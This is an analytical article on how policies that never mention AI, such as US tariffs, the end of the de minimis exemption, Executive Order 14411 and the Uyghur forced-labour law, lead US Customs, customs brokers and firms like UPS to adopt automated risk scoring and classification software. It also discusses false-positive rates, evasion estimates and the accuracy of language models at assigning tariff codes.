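# How policies that never mention AI lead governments and firms to adopt it

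## What indirect adoption of AI means

Indirect adoption occurs when a government or firm starts using an automated system to carry out a policy that does not mention AI or automation. The policy is usually about something else, such as import duties, deportation, welfare fraud or public spending. A legislature or president tells an agency to check more people or recover more money, and leaves the method to the agency. The agency cannot do the work with the staff it has, so it buys or builds software. Firms face the same pressure when a new rule requires them to verify or report more than their clerks can handle.

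Trackers of AI policy tend to miss indirect adoption because they start from laws about AI. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which covers the G20 countries, is based on automated searches of legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", followed by AI-based analysis of the texts and manual checks. A benefits law that didn't use such terms would probably not be counted, even if it led to widespread use of AI.

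### Unintended and unstated adoption

Adoption is unintended if nobody planned the system when the policy was made, and unstated if officials planned it but the policy doesn't mention it. For example, a parliament might double the number of benefit claims that a ministry must review each year. If a manager falls far behind and buys a tool two years later to pick out suspicious claims, the adoption is unintended. If the ministry had already assumed it would use such a tool when it estimated the bill's cost, the adoption is unstated. The law may be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as budget estimates, tender notices, minutes or testimony to an inquiry.

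Drafters often leave technology out of a law so that nobody has to amend it when the tools change. Leaving it out can also spare a government an unwelcome debate. Motive is hard to prove, but the distinction between unstated and unintended adoption depends only on whether a plan existed. If the agency had a system in mind, the adoption is unstated even if the legislators who voted had never heard of it. The distinction matters for oversight because requiring ministers to declare planned software when they introduce a bill could expose unstated adoption but not unintended adoption, where there is no plan to declare at that point.

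### Which software counts

An automated decision system is software that makes, or materially shapes, a decision about a person, firm or shipment. The definition includes software that only shapes decisions because software seldom formally makes the final one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* likewise counts a score that software presents to an officer as partial automation, even when the officer makes the final decision.

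Some of this software is rule-based, meaning it follows instructions people wrote. For example, an agency might hold every claim where the declared income differs from the tax record by more than a tenth. Governments have used automated decision systems since the mid-1980s, often with rules taken from legislation, according to *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023).

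In machine learning, by contrast, a program fits the rules to past data, rather than a person writing them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give fraud detection as an example. Staff label each past transaction as fraudulent or honest. A training program then finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups, and the finished model applies it to new, unlabelled transactions. The labels can introduce bias. If inspectors used to look mainly at one group of people, most of the known frauds will come from that group, and the model will direct inspectors back to it. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that training on historical data can perpetuate old biases and mistakes in this way.

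Risk scoring means ranking people, firms or shipments by how likely they are to break a rule, so that checks go to those ranked highest. The software can use a table of points, such as two for a late filing and five for a past penalty, or a trained model with thousands of inputs.

Official definitions of AI often leave out rule-based software. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that only execute rules written by people, and neither does the definition for US federal agencies in the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). A study of indirect adoption should include these systems, because a family that loses its benefit loses the same sum whether a person wrote the rule or software learned it from data. Winters (2022), in *What's in a name*, a survey of legal definitions for the US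 privacy group EPIC, argues that being less complex does not make a system less capable of harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran on a fixed formula, and the government eventually agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 wrongly levied debts.

Andrews prefers rule-based software for decisions about people, arguing that it always gives the same output for the same input and machine learning does not. This overstates the difference, since a trained scoring model also gives the same file the same score until someone retrains or replaces it. Consistency also doesn't help when the rule itself is wrong, because the software repeats the error on every file.

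It is also hard in practice to define AI by technique. Logistic regression is a long-established statistical method that turns a set of facts into a probability. The European Commission excludes it from the definition of AI when it is used to speed up mathematical optimisation. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, argues that the definition covers the same method when it helps to decide who is eligible for benefits. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, avoid the problem by defining their subject by the decision rather than the technique. They therefore cover both the British Home Office's rule-based tool for immigration decisions and the machine learning model that scores risk in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision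 Systems*, argues that the definition matters legally because systems it describes badly escape scrutiny, and the people they affect may lose a route to redress.

A definition based on decisions still needs a minimum threshold, or every spreadsheet would qualify. Canada's threshold is judgement, so it excludes a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age, or one that works out a cost from published prices. This is sensible as long as calculations that replace judgement still count, including a simple sum used in place of a caseworker's enquiries. Even then, the boundary will remain unclear. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, mapped such systems across the New South Wales government and reported that it is not always clear where a system starts and ends.

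### How a new rule creates demand for software

Suppose an agency has 50 reviewers who each read 8 files a day, or 400 in total. If 2,000 files arrive daily, the reviewers cover 20% of them. Then a new rule raises the number to 8,000, perhaps by lowering a threshold or ending an exemption. The rule doesn't have to mention how files are reviewed, but the same 400 files are now only 5% of the total.

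The agency has options other than software. It could hire more reviewers, but it would need 200 to get back to reading 20% of files and 1,000 to read them all. It could keep its 50 reviewers and have them read faster, but covering all 8,000 files would mean 160 per reviewer, or three minutes each in an eight-hour day. It could also accept reading only 5% and choose those files at random. Risk scoring appeals because it needs no extra reviewers and is supposed to pick the 400 files most worth reading. A hiring freeze, a tight deadline or a savings target makes it more appealing by ruling out the alternatives. None of this forces the agency to use software, though, and a legislature that paid for 150 extra reviewers along with the new rule would remove much of the pressure.

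### Why most flags can be wrong

Software flags a case when it rates the case as suspicious. A lawful case that it flags is a false positive. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent cases and 5% of the lawful ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

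Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%. The tool is not especially bad. Honest cases outnumber frauds by 99 to one, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. If *p* is the share of cases that are fraudulent, *c* the share of frauds that the tool catches and *w* the share of honest cases that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

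If fraud were ten times as common, with 1,000 frauds in the 10,000 cases, the same tool would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its flags would be right. This matters for indirect adoption because a rule that extends checks from a suspicious few to a whole population makes the tool more attractive but also lowers *p*, which makes its flags less reliable.

Headline accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. The tool in the table classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 cases correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Richardson notes more generally that figures for true and false positives, quoted without context, can mislead people who base decisions on them. Where the target is very rare, even an excellent tool produces mostly false flags. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*,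 by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, describes a city of a million people, 100 of them terrorists, and a surveillance system that errs 1% of the time. The system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right.

Real systems produce similar results. The Court of Justice of the EU noted in a June 2022 ruling on the automated screening of air passengers that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of every six matches in 2018 and 2019. At most 17% of the matches held up, close to the share in the table. The figure combines matches against databases with matches against pre-set criteria, so it does not measure risk scoring alone.

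A tool can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose the agency with 8,000 files a day uses the same tool, and 1% of the files are fraudulent. If its reviewers choose the 400 files they can read each day at random, they will find about 4 frauds. The tool flags 468 files, 72 of them fraudulent, and reviewers who read 400 of those will find about 62. That gain is why agencies buy such tools. But 68 flagged files a day will go unread. If the agency treats those flags as findings and stops the payments, it will cut off nearly 60 honest people every day. The Court made a similar point about passenger screening: there were so many false positives that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human checks that followed.

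### Three tests for a case

Software often arrives after a policy without arriving because of it, so each case has to pass three tests.

Reading a law or order is enough to tell whether it names AI. The White House's *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), the US customs order of June 2026, requires risk-based tiers for importers and recurrent vetting across the import trade, and it never mentions AI or automation. Only the policy's own text counts. If a budget paper or tender from the same months names a system, the policy still counts as one that doesn't mention AI, and that document becomes evidence that the adoption was unstated.

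The best evidence that a policy led an agency to adopt an AI system is a document in which the agency gives the policy as its reason, such as a budget request, a contract or a reply to auditors. Findings by a court or an inquiry also count. A supplier's brochure is weaker evidence, since the supplier benefits from the connection, and the fact that a system was adopted after a policy doesn't prove that the policy caused it. In the United States, one source is the AI use case inventory. Every federal agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must publish this list of its AI uses and update it at least once a year. US rules also have a category for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A system's absence from a register is weak evidence that it isn't in use. The US inventory need not include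 rule-based software, and Mark and Morison report that the Dutch public register held only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch agencies had reported.

The hardest test is whether the agency would have adopted the system without the policy, and the answer is usually a judgement. Useful evidence includes whether the agency had the tool, or a contract for it, before the policy, and whether similar agencies under no such policy also bought one. A more direct push may also explain the purchase. In the United States, OMB's memorandum of April 2025 tells agencies to speed up their use of AI, so an agency that bought a model after that date may have been following that instruction. In other cases, a policy may bring a purchase forward by some years or turn a small trial into routine use. If a rule leads an agency that already scored 2,000 files a day to score 8,000, the agency has adopted nothing new,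 but four times as many files go through the system.

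## US tariffs and AI screening of cargo

In 2025 and 2026 the United States set tariffs that differ widely by country and ended duty-free entry for low-value parcels. Both changes gave US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects imports and collects duty, much more to check. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the agency to gather more data about importers and to vet them repeatedly. The order does not mention AI, but four days later the president's trade adviser presented the order as a source of data for an AI system called the Detective Border.

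### Why CBP had more to check

A tariff that varies by country gives importers a reason to lie about where goods come from. Suppose the tariff on a product is 40% if it comes from China and 10% if it comes from Vietnam. An importer of $1 million of Chinese goods owes $400,000, but only $100,000 if the goods pass as Vietnamese. The usual method is transshipment, which means routing goods through a third country, where sometimes they are only relabeled. Transshipment is illegal when it is used to disguise origin and avoid duty.

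The goods count as Vietnamese only if work done in Vietnam turns them into a substantially different product. In its August 2026 report on transshipment, the White House complains that this test comes from case law instead of a precise statute, and that officials can apply it inconsistently. A model trained on past origin rulings would learn any inconsistencies in them.

US tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in 2025. The Supreme Court struck down many of the new tariffs on 20 February 2026, after the government had collected about $166 billion under them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Higher Tariff Enforcement Looms in Tandem With Refund Launch* (2026). The administration then imposed replacement duties under a 1974 trade law. *If your tariff was 0%, there's no need to commit fraud* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes trade experts who blame the tariffs themselves for the rise in evasion.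 The White House's report accepts that differences in rates alone can increase the incentive to transship illegally. The rates also keep changing. A truce with China is due to end on 10 January 2027, and US officials have until 28 February to decide whether Vietnam's handling of intellectual property calls for a trade response, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026).

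The second change suspended the "de minimis" exemption for small parcels, which let one person import up to $800 of goods a day without paying duty. The Trump administration ordered an end to the exemption for Chinese goods on 1 February 2025, began the phase-out on 2 May, and extended the suspension to all countries that July. In June 2026 CBP issued two rules suspending the exemption indefinitely for every mode of import (KPMG, *U.S. CBP indefinitely suspends de minimis exemption for all modes of importation*, 2026).

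About 1.36 billion parcels entered under the exemption in 2024, or 3.7 million a day. Five days after the February order, the technology policy think tank ITIF published *CBP Should Use AI To Manage Post-De Minimis Inspection Surge* (2025), which argued that CBP could either become the largest federal agency or automate. The low duty per parcel supports that argument. By December 2025 CBP had collected just over $1 billion on more than 246 million low-value shipments, according to Air Freight News' *CBP collects $1 billion since end of de minimis loophole* (2025). That is about $4 each, which five minutes of inspection would use up if an officer costs $50 an hour.

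### What the order requires

Executive Order 14411, which Trump signed on 3 June 2026, is about the importer of record, the person or firm legally answerable for an import and the duty owed on it. The nearest the White House text comes to technology is a phrase in its opening section about modernising systems and processes. Four of its requirements nonetheless produce the kind of data and repeated checking that suit software:

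- Importers must disclose who owns them, which businesses they are affiliated with, what assets they hold in the United States and how much they expect to import.
- CBP must sort importers into risk-based tiers, using their compliance history, past enforcement actions and audit results.
- The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, must set up recurrent vetting of everyone who seeks to take part in importing, including customs brokers and freight forwarders.
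- The department must take steps to make firms hand over the documents that the exporter gave to customs officials abroad.

The order also bars importers who are not in "good standing" from importing, and CBP judges standing partly by the record of an importer's affiliates. Most of these measures had a 180-day deadline, which fell on 30 November 2026.

Staff could do all of this by hand, but the order provides no extra staff, and the vetting has to be repeated indefinitely across the whole trade. Assigning risk tiers is a form of risk scoring, whether a clerk or a program does it.

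Technology appears in the documents that carry out the order. In September 2026 CBP published *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility*, a notice asking the public how it should write the new disclosure rules. CBP wants to compare foreign export papers with US declarations to spot dual invoicing, in which a seller shows one price to customs at home and a different one to the United States. It asks whether to demand the papers for all imported goods or for a random selection, and what to do with papers that are not in English. The notice also seeks "innovative technical solutions" for tracing supply chains. GHY's *CBP Seeks Input on Heightened Import Disclosure Requirements*, a trade services firm's summary, reports that these include AI-driven tools for detecting illegal transshipment. Someone reading only the order would have missed this interest in AI, which appeared in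 the rulemaking notices three months later.

Ownership data can help CBP collect debts even without AI. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) reports that CBP's audits found $1.16 billion of revenue lost through foreign importers of record between January 2020 and August 2026, of which the agency recovered $35.7 million, or about 3%. A foreign shell company can close before anyone collects what it owes. A rule that takes effect on 5 January 2027 therefore defines a beneficial owner as anyone who substantially controls a firm or holds at least 25% of it. Software can use the same data to connect a new importer to a past offender.

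### The Detective Border

In a Washington Times (2026) article on 7 June, Peter Navarro, the White House senior counselor for trade and manufacturing, wrote that the order would "accelerate" an AI-enabled Detective Border that CBP was already deploying. He said AI systems would use the disclosures, ownership records and foreign customs documents to detect fraud before goods reach the market. The August report from Navarro's office goes further, calling the order the "institutional backbone" of the Detective Border. The software would find suspicious shipments, and the order would give CBP the power to penalise the importers or exclude them.

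This is a case of unstated adoption. The order sends proposals for customs legislation to the president through Navarro, so his office was close to the drafting. An article written four days after the signing is strong evidence that officials already had the system in mind. It is weaker evidence of how far along the system was, because Navarro was promoting it.

The White House describes several functions, which are at different stages.

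| Function | How it works | Status in the August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting and anomaly detection | Software compares a shipment's data with normal patterns and directs officers to the likeliest offenders | In use |
| Image analysis | Software looks for cargo in X-ray images that does not match the declaration | AI already used in container inspection |
| Links between firms | Software connects importers through owners, affiliates and past violations | "Emerging" |
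| Factory capacity | Software checks whether a factory could have made what it exports | "Emerging" |
| Matching trade records | Software compares the records of the exporting and importing countries | "Emerging" |
| A single platform | One system combines the results of these checks | "Emerging" |

A capacity check compares what a plant can make with what it ships. If a plant has machines to make 100,000 motors a year and ships 500,000 to the United States, somebody else probably made most of them. Exiger, a supply chain software company, describes a similar approach that uses satellite images and information about equipment and parts. Exiger also looks for goods that leave China and reach the United States from a third country under the same product code and at a similar value. It treats a stay of less than 90 days in the third country as a sign that no real manufacturing happened there.

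Comparing two countries' trade records can already suggest evasion. Rogelberg notes that in 2025 China reported shipping $112 billion more to the United States than the United States reported receiving. A gap like that doesn't show who is responsible. The foreign export documents that the order requires would let CBP make the same comparison for a single shipment. This is probably the closest connection between the order's text and the system.

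It is harder to tell how much of this exists. The White House report's summary outlines a Detective Border that "would support" CBP, while a later chapter describes it in the present tense as continuously analysing global trade data. The report gives no launch date, contract or budget for the combined platform. *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (Curtis, 2026), a Bloomberg report from the same month, describes the administration as still developing it. CBP probably uses machine learning in its older targeting and scanning systems, and the platform joining them up was probably a plan or an early build in August 2026. Passing every shipping manifest and certificate of origin through AI is still only a goal.

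### Software that predates the tariffs

CBP was using machine learning before these tariffs. After the attacks of September 2001, its predecessor set up a National Targeting Center to screen cargo and travellers. In a 2022 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CBP described using its Automated Targeting System to identify cargo that needed more scrutiny. By 2023 the Department of Homeland Security had told Congress that CBP was using advanced machine learning models to look for fentanyl. That year CBP also hired Altana, another supply chain software company, for about $10 million over three years, mainly to find goods made with forced labour. When ITIF made its case for AI in February 2025, CBP's public inventory of AI uses already included a machine learning model for assessing inbound cargo.

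CBP has also given other reasons for buying AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Supply Chain Management* (2025), a slide deck it presented to customs officials from around the Pacific in mid-2025, the agency cites the growth of trade, more sophisticated smuggling and the need to cut costs. The slides never mention tariffs. CBP was also covered by the White House budget office's April 2025 instruction to speed up the use of AI.

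The rival account is therefore right that CBP would have used machine learning on cargo without Trump's second-term tariffs or the order, but it is less convincing about what happened next. The agency turned increasingly to AI under pressure to enforce the tariffs, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*, which republishes a June 2026 Bloomberg report. CBP signed a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, whose software automates trade compliance, and expected about $3.5 billion in new funding for technology and enforcement.

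Altana's work for CBP began with forced labour, but the company later also helped estimate how much tariff revenue CBP was missing. The tariffs and the end of the parcel exemption seem to have expanded and redirected an existing programme. The order has a narrower role, mainly supplying data and penalties. The Detective Border was already under way when Trump signed the order, so the order cannot have been the original reason for building the system.

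### How much evasion there is

The White House report justifies more spending on AI partly by the scale of illegal transshipment. It lists five estimates of the annual value of these goods, ranging from $40 billion to $303 billion.

| Source | Value of goods | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Goods rerouted through third countries, from a statistical model of 2023 trade |
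| White House Council of Economic Advisers | $60 billion | Rounded midpoint of a range from $34.2 billion to $89.6 billion |
| Exiger | $75 billion | Midpoint between $51.1 billion of suspicious shipments and a ceiling of about $100 billion |
| Department of Commerce | $109 billion | Fall in imports from China, in 459 product categories where imports from elsewhere rose |
| Altana | $303 billion | Goods that move from one facility to a second and then on to the United States |

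The five estimates vary widely because they measure different things. The Council of Economic Advisers looks for products where China lost share in the US market while a third country bought more from China and sold more to the United States. Its lower figure counts only the third country's gain since the 2018 tariffs, and its upper figure can include trade that existed before them. The Commerce figure measures replacement, so it rises when a US retailer switches from Chinese lamps to lamps actually made in India, even though no one has evaded a tariff. The White House acknowledges that Altana's method can include goods that underwent real manufacturing on the way.

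Commerce's stricter estimate is the most informative of the set. It counted goods only if the same region of a third country had imported a product from China and exported an exactly matching product to the United States in the same quarter. By this measure, the total for Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025 was $67 billion, with $28 billion in lost duty. Even this does not prove that the goods leaving were the goods that arrived. *Washington's $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that favours tariffs, cautions about its own matching that rising Chinese exports to a region can coincide with real growth in its factories.

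Estimates of lost revenue are even less certain, because they depend on the gap between the Chinese tariff and the one the importer paid. The White House assumes gaps of 25%, 35% and 45%, and estimates annual losses of $10 billion to $136 billion. It puts the average tariff on China near 50%, but the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, put it at about 23% in August 2026. If that is right, even the smallest assumed gap is larger than the average tariff. Rates were higher in 2025, so the assumptions fit that year better, but they are unreliable for estimating current losses.

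Other estimates are much lower. Bloomberg Economics put the duty lost through the mismatch between Chinese and US trade records since February 2025 at about $3.5 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *$112 Billion in Chinese Goods Slipped Past Trump’s Tariffs Last Year*. Figures also change meaning as people repeat them. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs warned of $40 billion in lost revenue on more than $200 billion of imports, whereas the White House says Goldman's $40 billion is the value of the goods.

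Two of the five estimates come from companies that sell tools for detecting evasion and so have a reason to find a large problem. Altana, a CBP contractor, produced the largest figure by far. Exiger's $75 billion is close to the government estimates, so commercial interest has not obviously inflated it. The White House uses Exiger's figure as the central case for its claim that transshipment displaces 450,000 American jobs. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing enough of the data for outsiders to repeat the calculations.

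### What the enforcement figures count

CBP found "post-release discrepancies" in 323,677 shipments in the 526 days after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, up from 93,744 in the 526 days before, according to the White House report. The revenue it assessed on them rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion. CBP found these problems after releasing the goods, so the counts exclude shipments that scanners stopped at the port. The revenue figures are what CBP demanded, which importers may not have paid. The second period ended around 30 June 2026, less than four weeks after Trump signed the order, so the order can explain almost none of the rise.

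A discrepancy also does not prove fraud. Gaia Dynamics, a company that sells software for checking customs entries, found discrepancies in 30.1% of simple entries and 80% of entries with at least 50 lines, according to Food Logistics' *Consolidated Administration and Processing of Entries System Reveals 30% Discrepancy Rate*. Overpayments came to $35 million and underpayments to $29.4 million, which looks more like confusion than cheating. Importers also lagged behind tariff changes, first paying too little and later too much. Software that compares declarations with current rates would find many errors in such a period, even if few were deliberate.

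Other official-looking totals measure different parts of the process:

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from reviewing entry summaries | $667.6 million | About $35 billion |
| Completed audits | 417 | 465 |
| Money collected from audits | $117.7 million | $235.5 million |
| Trade penalties issued | 2,204 | 2,432 |
| Money collected in penalties and damages | $26.3 million | $46.0 million |

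An entry summary is the form on which an importer declares the value, type and origin of goods and calculates the duty. The first row, from SupplyChainBrain, shows a more than fiftyfold rise. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reports that revenue from the same kind of review rose fivefold. Juno Logistics' *Rising Duty Evasion Signals Increased CBP Enforcement* attributes just over $1.2 billion of extra revenue in fiscal 2025 to stronger enforcement. These accounts cannot all describe the same quantity. The $667.6 million also seems inconsistent with the $9.6 billion that CBP assessed in the 526 days before the inauguration, because that period includes all of fiscal 2024. Assessed and recovered revenue are probably counted separately, but neither the White House nor the news reports reconcile the two figures.

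Higher tariffs would raise most of these totals even if CBP worked exactly as before. When the rate on a product triples, correcting the same false declaration brings in three times as much. The accounting firm PwC suggests that better data analytics may explain part of the shift in enforcement results. This is plausible, but none of the published totals separates cases found by software from those that began with a tip or an officer's hunch, and CBP processes thousands of outside allegations. The figures therefore show that enforcement grew, but not that AI made it more accurate.

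### Errors, notice and appeal

The White House and CBP have made large claims for the software without giving an error rate. In its 2025 slides, CBP says AI identifies high-risk shipments more accurately than traditional methods, but gives no figures. The August report does not include the share of flagged shipments that turned out to be lawful. CBP could test the software by having officers inspect some shipments at random alongside those the software chose, and comparing how often each group broke the rules. CBP has considered random checks for another purpose, since it asked about requesting export papers at random.

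There are some signs that cargo is being wrongly flagged. SupplyChainBrain reports that even importers in good standing are getting unexpected duty adjustments and more frequent flags from CBP. The cause could be bad software, but it could equally be frequent tariff changes or a general increase in checks. Wrongly flagging a shipment can delay an honest importer and add storage fees, and under the order a poor record can also count against the importer's affiliates.

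Senators questioned CBP about its use of AI well before the tariffs. In a letter dated 8 November 2023, Ron Wyden and Mike Crapo, the chairman and ranking member of the Senate Finance Committee (2023), asked which AI tools CBP had used for trade in the previous three years, whether anyone independent had tested them, and whether it had ever stopped using one because of concerns about how well it worked. They also asked whether CBP tells importers when it has used AI, and whether importers can challenge a decision based on its output. They requested answers by 8 December 2023, but CBP does not appear to have published a reply.

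The 2026 order creates no right that an importer could enforce in court and provides no hearing for a firm that loses its good standing, though it requires officials to follow existing administrative law. Navarro promised that compliant businesses would have "notice, process and the ability to adapt", but he was referring to new rules and gave no assurance about individual flags. Importers can already protest a duty assessment and then go to court, but the protest concerns the duty owed, so an importer can win without learning why CBP picked the shipment.

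The CBP directive *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Artificial Intelligence Use and Reporting* requires staff to review and track AI systems and to write impact assessments for those that affect civil rights or safety. It is unclear whether a risk score for a company or a container would count. The order also requires annual public reports on enforcement and, within a year, a report to the president on the order's effectiveness, but neither has to cover software. Officials could therefore meet every reporting duty in the order without disclosing how often the Detective Border is wrong.

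## Importers and customs brokers under the new tariffs

The tariffs and the end of the duty-free exemption also gave private firms more work. Each commercial import needs a customs declaration, called an entry, and many importers pay a customs broker, a specialist with a CBP licence, to prepare it. The brokers' trade association, NCBFAA (2026), reports that its members handle more than 97% of US entries and serve over 250,000 importers and exporters. US law still requires the importer of record to take "reasonable care" over the entry, so the importer is responsible for a wrong code whether a broker or a program suggested it.

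### How a product gets its tariff code

Tariff classification means giving a product a code from the Harmonized System, a list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains and almost every country uses. The first six digits are the same in all of these countries, and the United States adds four more (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, *ATLAS*, 2025).

In November 2025 Faraday Future, a Californian electric car company, asked CBP how to classify some robotic platforms from China. CBP answered 23 days later in *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (2025), which classified them under code 8479.89.9599.

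| Digits | What they cover | Who sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | Machinery and mechanical appliances | International |
| 8479 | Machines with their own function that the chapter does not list elsewhere | International |
| 8479.89 | Machines in that group without a more specific subheading | International |
| 8479.89.95 | The US line that fixes the ordinary duty | United States |
| 8479.89.9599 | A US category for trade statistics | United States |

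The same group has a separate subheading for industrial robots, 8479.50, which an importer could easily have chosen instead. Suppose, with invented rates, that the total duty on the platforms is 45%, including a special tariff of 25% that does not apply to industrial robots. An importer who enters $100,000 of platforms as industrial robots will pay $20,000 instead of $45,000. CBP can demand the missing $25,000 and may add a penalty. An importer who enters industrial robots as platforms overpays by the same amount.

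The ten-digit code is no longer enough to work out the duty. CBP's answer to Faraday Future listed four more numbers, all from the part of the US tariff schedule for temporary and special measures. Two of them were for emergency-powers tariffs. The Supreme Court struck down those tariffs ten weeks later, which changed the list of numbers to declare even though the platforms were the same. By March 2026 CBP was building a process to refund the emergency-powers duties, according to EY (2026).

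### Why the tariffs made software more valuable

Brokers have to repeat this work whenever the rates change. Sedensky (2025), in *53-year-old customs broker wants to 'Make Trade Boring Again'*, quotes a New Jersey broker whose cheese shipments used to need one tariff number per line and can now need five. The president of the brokers' association told Sedensky that some items take twice as long and that some firms have raised their fees. Many of the federal staff whom brokers used to ask for help had also retired or been laid off.

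US Customs and Border Protection issued fewer than 180 regulatory updates in 2020 and more than 520 in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* (2026), a page promoting the company's own customs software. On 24 July 2026 the United States put new tariffs on goods from 60 countries. US importers pay 10% on goods from countries that have committed to ban imports made with forced labour and 12.5% on goods from the others.

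Enforcement adds to the pressure to buy software. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice set up a joint task force on customs fraud, whose cases can lead to civil penalties or prosecution. Importers surveyed by PwC said CBP raised country of origin and tariff classification most often. But full audits are rare, with 465 in fiscal 2025, and the daily work of keeping codes and rates up to date is probably a stronger reason to buy software than fear of an audit.

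Software is also cheap. Yuvraj and Devarakonda estimated that GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model, could classify 1,000 products for about $3.30. A broker spending five minutes on each would need 83 hours.

The codes were often wrong, though. Yuvraj and Devarakonda, whose company sells a tariff tool, tested several models on 200 products from past CBP rulings. GPT-5-Thinking got all ten digits right for 25% of the products and the first six right for 55.5%. Their specialised model scored 40% and 57.5%. These were hard cases, since importers seldom ask for a ruling on an obvious product. On another test, of 632 products from an online marketplace, the best AI system in the original study got all ten digits right for 46.8%, compared with 95% for experienced people. Some of that test's official answers may be wrong, according to *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*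 (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Newer models probably do better on both tests.

Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for Chinese customs, explain how a wrong code can look right. Plastic thread for a 3D printer may be made of polylactic acid, which has its own code, 3907.70. A language model tends to choose that code because of the material. But the legal notes to the plastics chapter put the form of the finished article first, so the thread belongs under 39.16, the heading for plastic monofilaments. The model can still write a fluent justification that cites real rules, and a broker with hundreds of lines to check could easily accept it. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by making the software load the relevant notes at fixed steps. Their system got 64.2% of six-digit codes right on the marketplace test.

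### Forced labour and the market for supply-chain maps

A tariff code depends on the finished product, but the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 makes importers responsible for its materials too. Since June 2022, CBP has had to presume that goods involve forced labour, and bar them, if they were made wholly or partly in Xinjiang or by a company on a government list. The law sets no minimum, so a small amount of Xinjiang cotton is enough to trigger the presumption.

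An importer can get a detained shipment released in two ways. It can show that the goods have no connection to Xinjiang or a listed company, so the presumption of forced labor doesn't apply. Or it can accept the connection and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the goods were made without forced labor, which is very hard from abroad. Most importers will try the first way, by documenting where the goods came from. An importer without those documents loses the shipment even if no forced labor was used.

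The US importer of shirts sewn in Vietnam knows the sewing factory, but probably not the weaver, the spinner or the firm that supplied the raw cotton. If each firm has five suppliers, the importer has 155 firms to check within three steps of the factory. Supply-chain mapping software combines shipping records, company registers and ownership data, and uses machine learning to match different spellings of the same firm and to infer who probably supplies whom. It might show that the spinner bought from a Xinjiang company last year, but not whether that cotton went into these shirts. The importer still needs purchase orders and production records to establish that, and the software mainly helps identify which supplier to ask for them.

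The Act doesn't mention AI, but it requires the government to recommend "tools and technologies" that would help CBP trace goods from Xinjiang. CBP hired Altana for its forced-labour work in 2023, the year after enforcement began. This links the purchase to the law fairly strongly, although Congress clearly expected CBP to use some technology. CBP's use of Altana gives importers a reason to buy a similar supply-chain map, so they can find suspicious links before CBP does.

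Executive Order 14411 will probably increase the demand. It requires importers to disclose details of their supply chains and products, such as composition or grade, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The disclosure rules were not final at the end of November 2026, when CBP extended the comment period.

It is harder to show that importers bought mapping software because of the forced-labour law. In a survey for the Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Global Trade Report* (2025), 54% of trade professionals said their organisations used tools for supply-chain visibility. Those tools can include ordinary shipment tracking, and the survey had no question about why firms had bought them.

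### Whether firms adopted AI

The best evidence comes from UPS, a parcel carrier and one of the world's largest customs brokers. UPS (2025) reported a tenfold increase in daily customs entries after the duty-free exemption ended. Supply Chain Dive (2026) gives the company's figures for packages entering the United States.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packages cleared per day | 13,000 | 112,000 |
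| Cleared without manual work | 21% | 90% |
| Left for staff (calculated) | About 10,300 | 11,200 |

The number of packages at UPS rose almost ninefold, but the number that staff had to handle rose by only about 9%. At the March rate of automation, staff would have had to handle about 88,000 packages a day. Carol Tomé, the chief executive, told investors that UPS had added agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to manage the extra volume and complexity. This is strong evidence of indirect adoption because the firm names the policy as its reason.

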